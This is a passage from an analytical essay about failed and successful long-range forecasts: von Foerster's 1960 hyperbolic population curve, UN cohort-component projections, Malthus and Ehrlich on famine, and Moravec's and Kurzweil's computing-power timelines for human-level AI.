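| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
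| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 1.2 |

The curve was about 7% too low in the year of publication. The paper plots an estimate for 1958 but, according to a note, leaves it out of the calculation. In 1960 the curve was growing at 1.5% a year, while the real population was growing at about 2%. The gap widened until the mid-1970s, when the real population was about 12% ahead. By then the real growth rate had passed its peak, while the curve's was still rising. The curve took almost twenty more years to catch up. For most of that time its growth rate was too high, which gradually made up for its earlier shortfall.

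This also explains why accounts date the failure differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the divergence in the late 1970s, roughly when the growth rates crossed. MacEachern and others put it at about 1993, when the totals crossed. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was slightly ahead of schedule at the halfway point, which he put at 1994, but that it no longer fit the model once he added data up to 2010. The gap becomes obvious on a chart only around 2000.

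A simple exponential would have done worse in the medium term. An article in The New York Review of Books continued the growth rate of the 1950s and arrived at 7.41 billion people in 2000, about 20% too many. The hyperbola was 12% too high, so a forecaster comparing the two in that year would have preferred it, even though it reaches infinity in 2026. The hyperbola was closer because it started too low, and comparing only totals doesn't distinguish that from a correct theory of growth.

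By 1990 Umpleby was describing the dispute as a scientific revolution, in which demographers assumed stability and natural scientists observed instability. The population fell below the curve about four years later.

### Births, deaths and the assumption that failed

Von Foerster and his students began their paper by writing the growth rate as the birth rate minus the death rate. They then replaced the difference with a single quantity that rises with population. A total of 2.5 billion people could result from many births and many deaths or from few of each, so none of the 24 population estimates could show which rate was changing.

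Population growth accelerated mostly because death rates fell. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how medicine, hygiene and better food let more children survive, while families had no more babies than before. This kind of acceleration has a limit, because the death rate can't fall below zero, and once almost every child survives, further medical progress adds little to growth.

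The birth rate in 1960 was roughly 35 per thousand a year. If that rate had held and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.5% a year. The curve passes 3.5% in 1998. By 2020 it requires growth of more than 14% a year, and by early 2024 about 34%. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so even with no deaths, growth of 34% would have required them to bear more than one child each a year on average. Anyone who knew the 1960 birth rate could therefore have shown that the curve would fail before the end of the century, whatever coalitions people formed.

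The curve failed much earlier than that because the birth rate fell too. As fewer children died, parents had fewer of them, and contraception and the move to cities reduced births further. Demographers call this fall in deaths followed by a fall in births the demographic transition. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, which is almost exactly the cut the paper called for. Population is still growing, partly because death rates have also fallen. It also kept growing after the growth rate began to fall because populations in poor countries were young (Moffett 1994, *Population Question Revisited*).

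The forecast depended on the assumption that births would stay high while deaths fell, which its close fit to past data did not test. The world birth rate had never fallen far during the centuries the data covered, so a theory in which parents have fewer children when more survive could have fitted equally well. More estimates of the total population, however accurate, wouldn't have shown which theory was right. The only evidence of what happens to births after deaths fall was in national records. By 1960, several European countries had been through the demographic transition, and in each of them births had fallen after deaths did. These countries held a small share of the world's population and the change was recent, so it barely showed in the world total.

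Von Foerster and his co-authors were wrong about how many children families would have, but they were right that food production would keep up with population growth. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did, and that didn't happen.

### Refitting the curve

A hyperbola's date and exponent are both adjustable, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette used data up to 2000. When they set the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Other researchers have reported exponents from 0.7 to 1. The original paper's error of 0.009 therefore greatly understates how much the exponent can vary with different data and reasonable fitting choices.

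Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus 10 years. They knew that the growth rate had peaked, in 1970 by their estimate, and took this as the start of a gradual departure from the curve that would end in a change of regime instead of an infinite population. That is a sensible reading of a hyperbola, but it leaves little to test, because it fits both accelerating and slowing population growth.

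Yakovenko's refit makes a more definite claim. He used data to 2023. On his plot of 1/N, the years from 1700 to 2000 form a nearly straight line that points to a singularity in 2030. After 2000 the data bend upwards, away from zero. He described the bend with a formula from physics:

1/N = √((tₛ − t)² + τ²) / C

Far from tₛ, the constant τ (tau) has little effect, and the formula is nearly the old hyperbola. Close to tₛ, τ keeps 1/N above zero, so the population peaks instead of reaching infinity. With tₛ = 2030 and τ = 32 years, the population peaks at 8.23 billion and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. Yakovenko explains the cutoff by noting that hyperbolic growth can't keep accelerating once its characteristic time is as short as a human life.

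Yakovenko's formula fits three centuries of data well, as the 1960 curve fitted twenty centuries. But the population peak it predicts may already be out of date. The Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* gives a current population of about 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's, so the comparison isn't exact. The growth rate is a better test. His formula predicts that growth will slow to 0.4% a year by 2026, but the actual rate is still above 0.8%. The UN's central projection is that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its projected peak earlier, and says that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings.

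The half of the curve after 2030 is not based on any data. It falls as steeply as the first half rises because of the symmetry of the formula, which does not include birth rates. The physicist Sergei Kapitza instead chose a formula that levels off, and predicted in 1996 that the number of people added each year would peak around 2007. He later changed the predicted peak to 2000, after the yearly increase had already begun to fall.

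### When the date arrived

Much of the coverage in late 2026 wrongly described the 1960 curve as exponential. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) did so on 13 November. The forecast was unusual because its curve reached infinity on a particular date, which an exponential never does.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture was correct at exactly the moment when it stopped being correct. Population growth reached its highest rate in history in the early 1960s, and Cohen added that nobody knew it at the time. His account is fair to the data available in 1960, which showed only a rate that had been rising for centuries, but it is too generous to the paper's mechanism, because the limit on births was already known.

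In an essay in *Science* in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall wrote that hyperbolic growth had "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which had been too low in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), Birchenall thinks von Foerster mistook the temporary conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Birchenall compares von Foerster to an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic period and expected today's population by the year 1000.

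Yakovenko's calculation for the early period errs in the opposite direction, because extending the slow exponential growth of 10,000 to 3000 BCE to the present gives far too few people. The direction of the error probably depends on how much of the later acceleration the observer includes.

Birchenall ended with his own doomsday date, calculating that if the whole world lost population at Japan's current rate of 0.77% a year, the last person would disappear on Tuesday 5 May 3108. The calculation as Nautilus reports it doesn't quite work, because at that rate nearly two million people would still be alive on that day.

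## Population projections built from births and deaths, and their accuracy

In 1958, two years before von Foerster and his students published their hyperbola, United Nations demographers projected a world population of 6.28 billion for the year 2000. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion, much closer to their projection than to the hyperbola or a simple exponential. They forecast births and deaths separately instead of fitting a curve to the total, using an early form of what demographers now call the cohort-component method. They were also lucky, because two of their largest errors offset each other.

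### Moving a population forward by age

A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, describes how the UN applies the method. For each country, the forecaster starts with the number of men and women in each five-year age group and then moves forward five years at a time:

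1. Apply a death rate to each group. The survivors become the next older group.
2. Apply birth rates to the women of childbearing age. The surviving babies become the new youngest group.
3. Add the expected net number of migrants at each age.
4. Repeat, starting from the new population.

A small example has three age groups of 25 years each, no migration, and men and women counted together. Everyone in the youngest group survives the next 25 years, 80% of the middle group do, and nobody in the oldest group does. People have all their children, f per person, as they pass from the youngest group to the middle one. Each step is then:

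- next 0–24 group = f × present 0–24 group
- next 25–49 group = present 0–24 group
- next 50–74 group = 0.8 × present 25–49 group

Suppose that f has been 1.5, or three children per couple, for several generations, so that the population grows by half every 25 years. In year 0, f falls to 1, the replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the one before. (The real replacement level is about 2.1 children per woman, because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born.)

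| Year | Aged 0–24 | Aged 25–49 | Aged 50–74 | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 600 | 320 | 1,820 |
| 25 | 900 | 900 | 480 | 2,280 |
| 50 | 900 | 900 | 720 | 2,520 |
| 75 | 900 | 900 | 720 | 2,520 |

The population grows by another 38% after couples stop having more than two children. The number of births stays the same, but large generations gradually replace the smaller ones born before them. Demographers call this growth population momentum. The final level of 2,520 million follows from the age groups in year 0, provided fertility and survival stay as assumed. Pearl and Reed, who fitted a logistic curve to the American population, had to infer their ceiling from the shape of the curve.

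The world is now going through something similar. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today. The demographer Frank Swiaczny explains in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* that the population is still growing because large generations are reaching childbearing age and people are living longer.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared the UN's past forecasts of world population in 2000 with the UN's latest estimate for that year, 6.06 billion. Every forecast was too high, by 2.8% on average. The errors ranged from 1% for the 1996 forecast to 7% for the 1968 forecast, and the 1958 forecast was off by 3.6%. The report's main explanation was that fertility had fallen faster than expected in several countries during the 1990s.

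The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000 by about 2%, nearly as much as the average error that the panel measured. IPS Noticias' *Ignorar las realidades demográficas* (2026) gives 6.2 billion, in line with the UN's 2024 figures. Against that estimate, the 1958 forecast was 1 or 2% too high and the 1996 forecast was about 1% too low, so a forecast made 42 years ahead did roughly as well as one made four years ahead.

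Estimates of past populations change often. Between 1951 and 1996 the UN revised its figure for the 1950 world population 17 times, 13 of them upwards. Its first forecasts, from the early 1950s, ran only to 1980, so they don't appear in the record of forecasts for 2000. They started from too low a population and projected too little growth, partly because the UN's figure for China was about 100 million too low until the results of the 1953 census came in.

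A later forecast was also accurate. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter about the UN, reports that the UN's 1984 projection of when the world's population would reach eight billion was right to within a few months. The population reached eight billion in November 2022, 38 years after the projection.

### Errors for single countries

Governments mostly plan for one country, and country forecasts have been much less accurate. The National Research Council also checked nine sets of forecasts that the UN, the World Bank and the U.S. Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994. The table shows the average error across countries, ignoring direction, and the average bias, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The last column shows the error of a simple rule that assumes each country keeps growing at its rate from the previous five years.

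| Years ahead | Average error | Average bias (too high) | Error of the constant-growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 3.4% | 14.5% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 5.8% | 22.6% |

The comparison unfairly favours the simple rule, which seems more accurate for the first ten years, because the panel applied it to the starting populations and growth rates as known in 1998. The demographers used the figures of their time, which were already off by 3.3% on average. After adjusting for this, the panel found that the demographers' errors over 20 years were about two-thirds as large as the rule's. Still, a forecaster looking ten years ahead would have gained more from an accurate census than from a better model of births and deaths.

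Some projections started from very inaccurate population figures. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, when demographers had expected 123 million. Errors in the starting population account for at least 60% of the bias in five-year forecasts but only about 10% in 30-year ones, because errors in birth, death and migration rates have more time to accumulate.

Errors were smallest for industrial countries and largest for the Middle East and North Africa, where 25-year forecasts missed by almost 25% on average. Much of that error came from migration, such as the sudden movement of workers to the oil states. Forecasters got even the direction of net migration right in only 60% of cases. Errors were also larger for small countries, with forecasts 20 years ahead missing by 19% for those with fewer than a million people and by 4% for those with more than 100 million.

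Forecasts of world population are accurate in large part because forecasters take particular care over the largest countries, which hold about 60% of the world's people. Migration doesn't affect the world total, and forecasts that were too high for some countries partly offset those that were too low for others.

### Why errors in births and deaths cancelled

Errors in forecast births and deaths also offset each other. Keilman compared the 1958 forecast with what happened between 1950 and 1990. Its birth rate was too high by an average of 0.55 percentage points a year, a huge error for a population growing at 2%, but its death rate was too high by 0.70 points. Since growth is births minus deaths, the forecast growth rate was too low by only about 0.15 points on average.

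The errors also offset each other over time. Until 1975 the forecast death rate was further off than the forecast birth rate, and the forecast population grew 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year too slowly. After 1975 the birth rate was further off, and the forecast population grew about 0.25 points a year too fast. The forecast therefore fell behind the real population and later caught up, as the hyperbola did.

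This probably wasn't pure chance. Death rates and birth rates both fall during the demographic transition, and the UN's demographers expected it to go more slowly than it did. That mistake tends to make forecasts of both rates too high. But the two errors need not be similar in size, or even in the same direction. In the Soviet Union, life expectancy stagnated after 1970, so forecast death rates were too low while forecast birth rates were too high.

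A forecast's total population can hide errors in particular age groups. UN forecasts for Europe and Northern America made 15 years ahead had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. At ages 15 to 64, errors for large regions stayed within about 2%, since nearly all of those people were already alive when the forecast was made. The forecasts were therefore least reliable for the age groups that ministries needed to plan schools and pensions.

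The three-group example shows the same effect. Suppose a forecaster in year 0 expects f to be 1.1 instead of 1, and 70% of the middle group to survive instead of 80%. After 25 years the forecast has 10% too many young people and 12.5% too few old people, but the total is only 1.3% too high. The errors cancel less over time, and the total is 7.5% too high after 50 years and 18% too high after 75. This is because the extra children in the forecast have children of their own, whereas people over 50 don't, so an error in their survival doesn't compound.

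In the real forecasts, too, errors in fertility explained three to four times as much of the variation in forecast error as errors in mortality did. Accurate totals up to 2000 are therefore weak evidence that projected totals for 2100, about a century ahead, will be accurate.

### What the method still has to assume

A fitted curve uses only population totals, whereas the cohort-component method also uses what is known about people, including the limit on births that the hyperbola left out. Most of the people who will be alive in 30 years have already been born. Because the method treats births and deaths separately, a forecaster can also use the experience of countries where both have already fallen.

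But the method doesn't predict birth and death rates, so forecasters extrapolate those rates instead of the size of the population. Keilman calls the UN's projections "surprise-free" because they assume steady social and economic development. The National Research Council lists several unknowns, including how low fertility will fall, whether new diseases will raise death rates and how migration to industrial countries will change. Keilman also reports that studies of a few industrial countries found only a weak link between more sophisticated methods and more accurate forecasts.

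### When the world's population will peak

The UN (2024) projected that the world population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than it was a decade earlier. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN's estimate of the chance that the population will peak this century rose from 30% to 80% over the same decade.

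The UN also publishes a low variant, which assumes about half a child fewer per woman than the central projection, and a high variant, which assumes half a child more. In the low variant, the population would peak at 8.9 billion in 2053 and fall to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). In the high variant, it would not peak this century.

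Other forecasters mostly expect an earlier peak than the UN does. In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington estimated fertility from women's education and access to contraception, and put the peak at 9.7 billion in 2064. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna divides the population by education as well as age and sex, because educated women tend to have fewer children. Its recent central projection peaks at about 10.1 billion around 2080, close to the UN's.

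The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the earliest of these peaks, at about 9 billion people around 2056. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report, says that they analysed 236 countries and found fertility falling in 219, with no sign of levelling off in any. Their date is an extrapolation of birth rates and assumes that this trend continues.

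| Projection | Peak (billions) | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, central | 10.3 | mid-2080s |
| Wittgenstein Centre | 10.1 | about 2080 |
| IHME | 9.7 | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 | about 2056 |
| UN, low variant | 8.9 | 2053 |

The main disagreement is over what happens to fertility once it is low. UN demographers have tended to assume a partial recovery. The American advocacy group C-Fam, in *UN population report foresees rapid global aging*, objects that an earlier edition of the UN projections had Japan's fertility rising from 1.3 to 1.81 by 2050 without explaining how. That edition projected 11.2 billion people in 2100. The 2019 edition lowered this to 10.9 billion, and the 2022 edition had the population peaking at 10.4 billion in 2086.

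The recent downward revisions are not a reliable guide to the direction of the next one. The UN's forecast for 2100 was about 10.1 billion in 2011, then rose by a billion before falling back to almost the same figure today. The next revision may well be downwards too, since recent fertility figures have mostly come in low.

Births in China are already below the UN's central projection. Wood Mackenzie reports 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, between the 6.2 that the UN expected and the 4.7 in its low variant. China's population was also 9.6 million below the UN's projection, but the low birth rate can't explain much of that gap. A shortfall of 0.6 births per 1,000 is about 0.8 million babies a year in a country of 1.4 billion, or under two million in two years. Most of the rest probably comes from different estimates of China's starting population.

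A newer UN projection would help, but in September 2026 the UN still listed the 2024 edition as its latest. The UN normally publishes a new edition every two years, and Wood Mackenzie expected the next in July 2026. [Re]Group says UN budget cuts have postponed it to 2027.

### From more people to famine

Two of the most famous population forecasts were wrong mainly about the consequences of growth. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best rise by a fixed amount every 25 years. After 225 years, the population would have grown 512-fold and the food supply only tenfold. Because a population can't outgrow its food supply for long, he expected famine, disease and poverty, or delayed marriage, to hold the population down.

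Those 225 years ended in 2023. Malthus took a billion as a round figure for the world's population, so his rule gives enough food for ten billion people. The actual population was about eight billion, and it ate better on average than people had in 1798. His limit on food was therefore not far off for the whole period, although in the later decades output grew much faster than his rule allows. His larger mistake was about births. He expected people with more food to have more surviving children until the food ran short again, but in country after country, people who became richer had fewer.

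Paul Ehrlich made the more specific forecast in *The Population Bomb*, which opens by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicts that hundreds of millions of people would starve. He was right that the population would keep growing fast, as the world gained more than 1.7 billion people between 1968 and 1990. But the terrible famines of the 1970s and 1980s, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed millions of people at most, and war and failures of distribution were among the main causes.

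Food production grew faster than the population. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the supply per person rose from about 2,200 kilocalories a day in 1961 to nearly 3,000 in the early 2020s. The population grew about 2.6-fold over the same period, so the total supply must have grown about 3.5-fold. These figures are averages that include wasted food, and roughly 700 million people were still undernourished in the early 2020s.

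Someone making the same argument today would have to show that this growth can't continue. dpa-AFX reports that experts think the earth could feed 10.3 billion people under optimal conditions, but not under present ones. Swiaczny adds that what people produce and consume matters more than their number. Even an accurate population projection can't settle that question.

### Warnings that change the outcome

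Defenders of Malthus and Ehrlich reply that the disasters didn't happen partly because people heeded the warnings. In principle this is a good point, because a warning that leads people to prevent a famine is useful even though its forecast turns out wrong. The National Research Council notes that governments may adopt policies in response to projections, which makes accurate forecasting harder.

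The main response to hunger was the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice along with fertiliser and irrigation. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding the wheat research in Mexico in the 1940s, partly out of concern about population growth. Indian farmers were sowing the new wheat before Ehrlich's book came out, and the 1968 harvest was about a third larger than any before it. So the general worry about food that people had voiced since the 1940s helped prompt the response, but Ehrlich's book did not. He had also said that nothing could prevent the famines, and that claim was false whether or not anyone responded to it.

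The effect on birth rates is harder to judge. In the late 1970s Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women continued to have three children each. His projections helped persuade the government to adopt the one-child policy in 1980. China now has only 1.4 billion people, but not necessarily because of the policy. Chinese fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade, and it also fell a long way in neighbouring countries that had no such limit. China began allowing all couples a second child in 2016, and its birth rate in 2025 was the lowest on record.

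## From computing power to a date for human-level machines

One way to forecast when machines will reach human-level intelligence is to estimate how many operations the human brain performs each second, extend the trend in how much computing a fixed sum buys, and find the year when that sum will buy as much computing as the brain performs. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made this method famous. Forecasts based on computing power alone can go wrong in the same way as Paul Ehrlich's, which were right that the world's population would keep growing but wrong about what would follow.

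### Moravec's retina

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, so Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose work a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
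2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the risky step, because it assumes that imitating the rest of the brain takes as much computation per unit of volume as imitating the retina. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹², a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

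Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

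Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and his curve put that in the 2020s. In his magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, which would leave some time to develop the software.

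His earlier dates had been much sooner. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how they moved, and the table sets them beside Kurzweil's.

| Forecast | Brain (operations a second) | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
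| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2023 |

The 1974 date assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. The hardware forecast from the late 1970s came true in December 1996, when a supercomputer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, passed 10¹² operations a second. By then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, and nobody had a program that would have made the machine intelligent.

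### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the human brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, which would delay the date by 15 years if computing power doubled every two years. He still arrived at about 2023 because he assumed that the simple calculations in a neural network would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

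His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its ceiling. He identified five for computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When he plotted 49 machines from the whole twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards, which means faster-than-exponential growth. Computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. His fitted curve is:

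log₁₀(calculations a second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The right-hand side is 9.4 in 2000, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second, and about 16 in 2023. The doubling time on this curve falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

Kurzweil also proposed a driver. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy. If N is spending on computers, then:

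dW/dt = c × N × W

With constant spending, W grows exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially, then the logarithm of W does too, which is the double exponential that Kurzweil wanted. (The solution he printed has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly, but the equation does lead to the right curve.)

The record of chip research contradicts this model, in which more research effort should speed up growth. Bloom and colleagues found that it took an 18-fold increase in effort just to keep transistor counts growing at a constant rate.

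### How much the brain estimate matters

If the estimate for the brain is wrong, the date moves by:

years of delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

A thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing power is about ten doublings, so with a two-year doubling time it delays the date by 20 years. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a printed discussion, Edward Rothstein suggested that Kurzweil had underestimated the brain by many orders of magnitude. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay the date by only nine years, a millionfold error by 17 and a billionfold error by 26.

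| Brain estimate too low by | Kurzweil's delay | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 40 years | 50 years |
| 1 billion | 26 years | 60 years | 75 years |

Kurzweil was right that, under exponential growth, even huge errors in estimating the brain's computing power shift the forecast date only modestly. But the date depends at least as much on the doubling time, which his figures put at about 11 months. In 2000, $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations a second, and that number must double 23 times to reach 2 × 10¹⁶, the estimate for the brain. This would happen in 2023 with a doubling every year, in 2034 with one every 18 months, and in 2046 with one every two years.

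### What a thousand dollars bought

Moravec's hardware forecast came true. A thousand dollars in 1997 was worth about $2,000 in January 2025, when Nvidia released the RTX 5090 graphics card at a list price of $1,999. The card performs about 105 trillion operations a second, just above his figure for the brain. This comparison somewhat favors his forecast, because the card reaches that speed only on work that splits into thousands of parallel parts, and the rest of the computer costs extra.

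His memory forecast was much less accurate. He thought a brain-like machine would need 100 million megabytes, and he noted that computers had always come with about one megabyte for each million instructions they could run per second. The card has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of what he thought was needed.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. In 2023, $1,000 in 2001 money bought about 90 trillion operations a second on a graphics card, roughly 200 times less than his forecast required. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is closer to the simple calculations he had in mind, the gap was about 30-fold. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a sceptic's blog post, put the shortfall at about 1,000-fold, but it used the price of a complete desktop computer. Counting only the price of graphics cards would have reduced the shortfall to about 300-fold.

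Kurzweil's curve predicted 22 doublings in computing power per dollar between 2000 and 2023, but there were about 15, or one every 18 months. That is still a 35,000-fold improvement, even though clock speeds stopped rising around 2004. Graphics chips took over from ordinary processors, much as he had said a new technology would, but progress did not accelerate as he had predicted. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that computing power per dollar on graphics chips doubled only about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

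### Milestones on logarithmic paper

Kurzweil also used evidence from outside computing. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) charts milestones from the early universe to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards zero as the present approaches.

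The physicist Theodore Modis writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that he compiled the data by gathering 302 events, mostly from other people's lists, and grouping them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

A list like this gives a straight line even if nothing is accelerating. Suppose that someone in any era remembers about three important events for every tenfold span of age. The events might be 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years old. The gap after each one is then always 54% of its age, so:

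log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.54)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1. Modis's list has just under three milestones for every tenfold span. A historian writing in the year 1000 with the same habits of memory would have drawn the same line, but pointing to the year 1000. Modis admits that fading memory "by itself would suffice" to produce the pattern. Kurzweil's series on computing doesn't have this problem because it measures machines rather than opinions about what was important.

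### Modis's rival curve

Modis used 28 milestones to forecast later ones. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then a constant divided by that time, so his values for change are calculated only from the dates. He fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to them. On the exponential curve, the next milestones come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 there is one every six days. On the S-curve, they come in 2033, 2078 and 2146, and the rate of change peaked in the mid-1990s.

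The exponential version has clearly failed, since nothing like the transistor now arrives every week. Kurzweil never endorsed its date of 2022, but his own rate hasn't proved much more accurate. He wrote in 2001 that the next 25 years would bring 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and that the twentieth century had brought only about 25 years' worth. The years from 2001 to 2026 should therefore have seen four times as much progress as the twentieth century. Progress has no agreed unit, but American life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the twentieth century and has risen by about two since.

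Modis's S-curves were too low. He expected Internet use to level off at 72% of Americans and 67% of people in the European Union, and to reach 33% in the rest of the world within about a decade. It has passed 90% in the United States and the EU, and most people elsewhere are now online. He expected transistors per processor to rise at most eightfold, but they rose 30-fold, from 3.1 billion in Intel's largest processor of 2012 to 92 billion in Apple's M3 Max of 2023. He also expected American economic growth to slow steadily from 2013, but it averaged about 2.4% a year over the next 12 years, up from 1.8% over the previous 12. Wagenvoort's simulations would lead one to expect such low ceilings.

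It is too early to judge his date of 2033. If the AI systems that became popular in 2022 count as a milestone, they came 13 years after the exponential curve's date of 2009 and 11 years before the S-curve's date of 2033.

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that Modis had attacked a straw man. Kurzweil wrote that he had made the point about S-curves himself, and that car accidents and economic output are irrelevant because his law covers only information technologies. His complaint about car accidents is fair, but the restriction makes the law hard to test because Kurzweil decides when a field has become an information technology. He says that medicine recently became one and that shavers are not one "yet".

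Modis's better argument is that a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve and level off. Kurzweil replied that physics leaves room for a trillionfold improvement in computing. Even if he is right, a distant limit doesn't show that engineers will keep approaching it at the same pace. The evidence that a new technology always arrives in time is four transitions from one technology to the next, all in one industry.

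### Scoring the dated predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which several people have scored.

| Assessor | Year predicted | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
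| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, rated 115 of his predictions as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years, and he defended the category by arguing that he had dated his predictions by decade. He read his predictions generously. For example, he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players pinned to blouses as fulfilling his prediction that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery.

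The independent assessors rated each prediction on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. *Assessing Kurzweil*, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, reports the two sets of results for 2009. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that assessors rated 52% of those predictions as plainly false. Many of the false predictions were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could fool people into thinking the caller was in the room.

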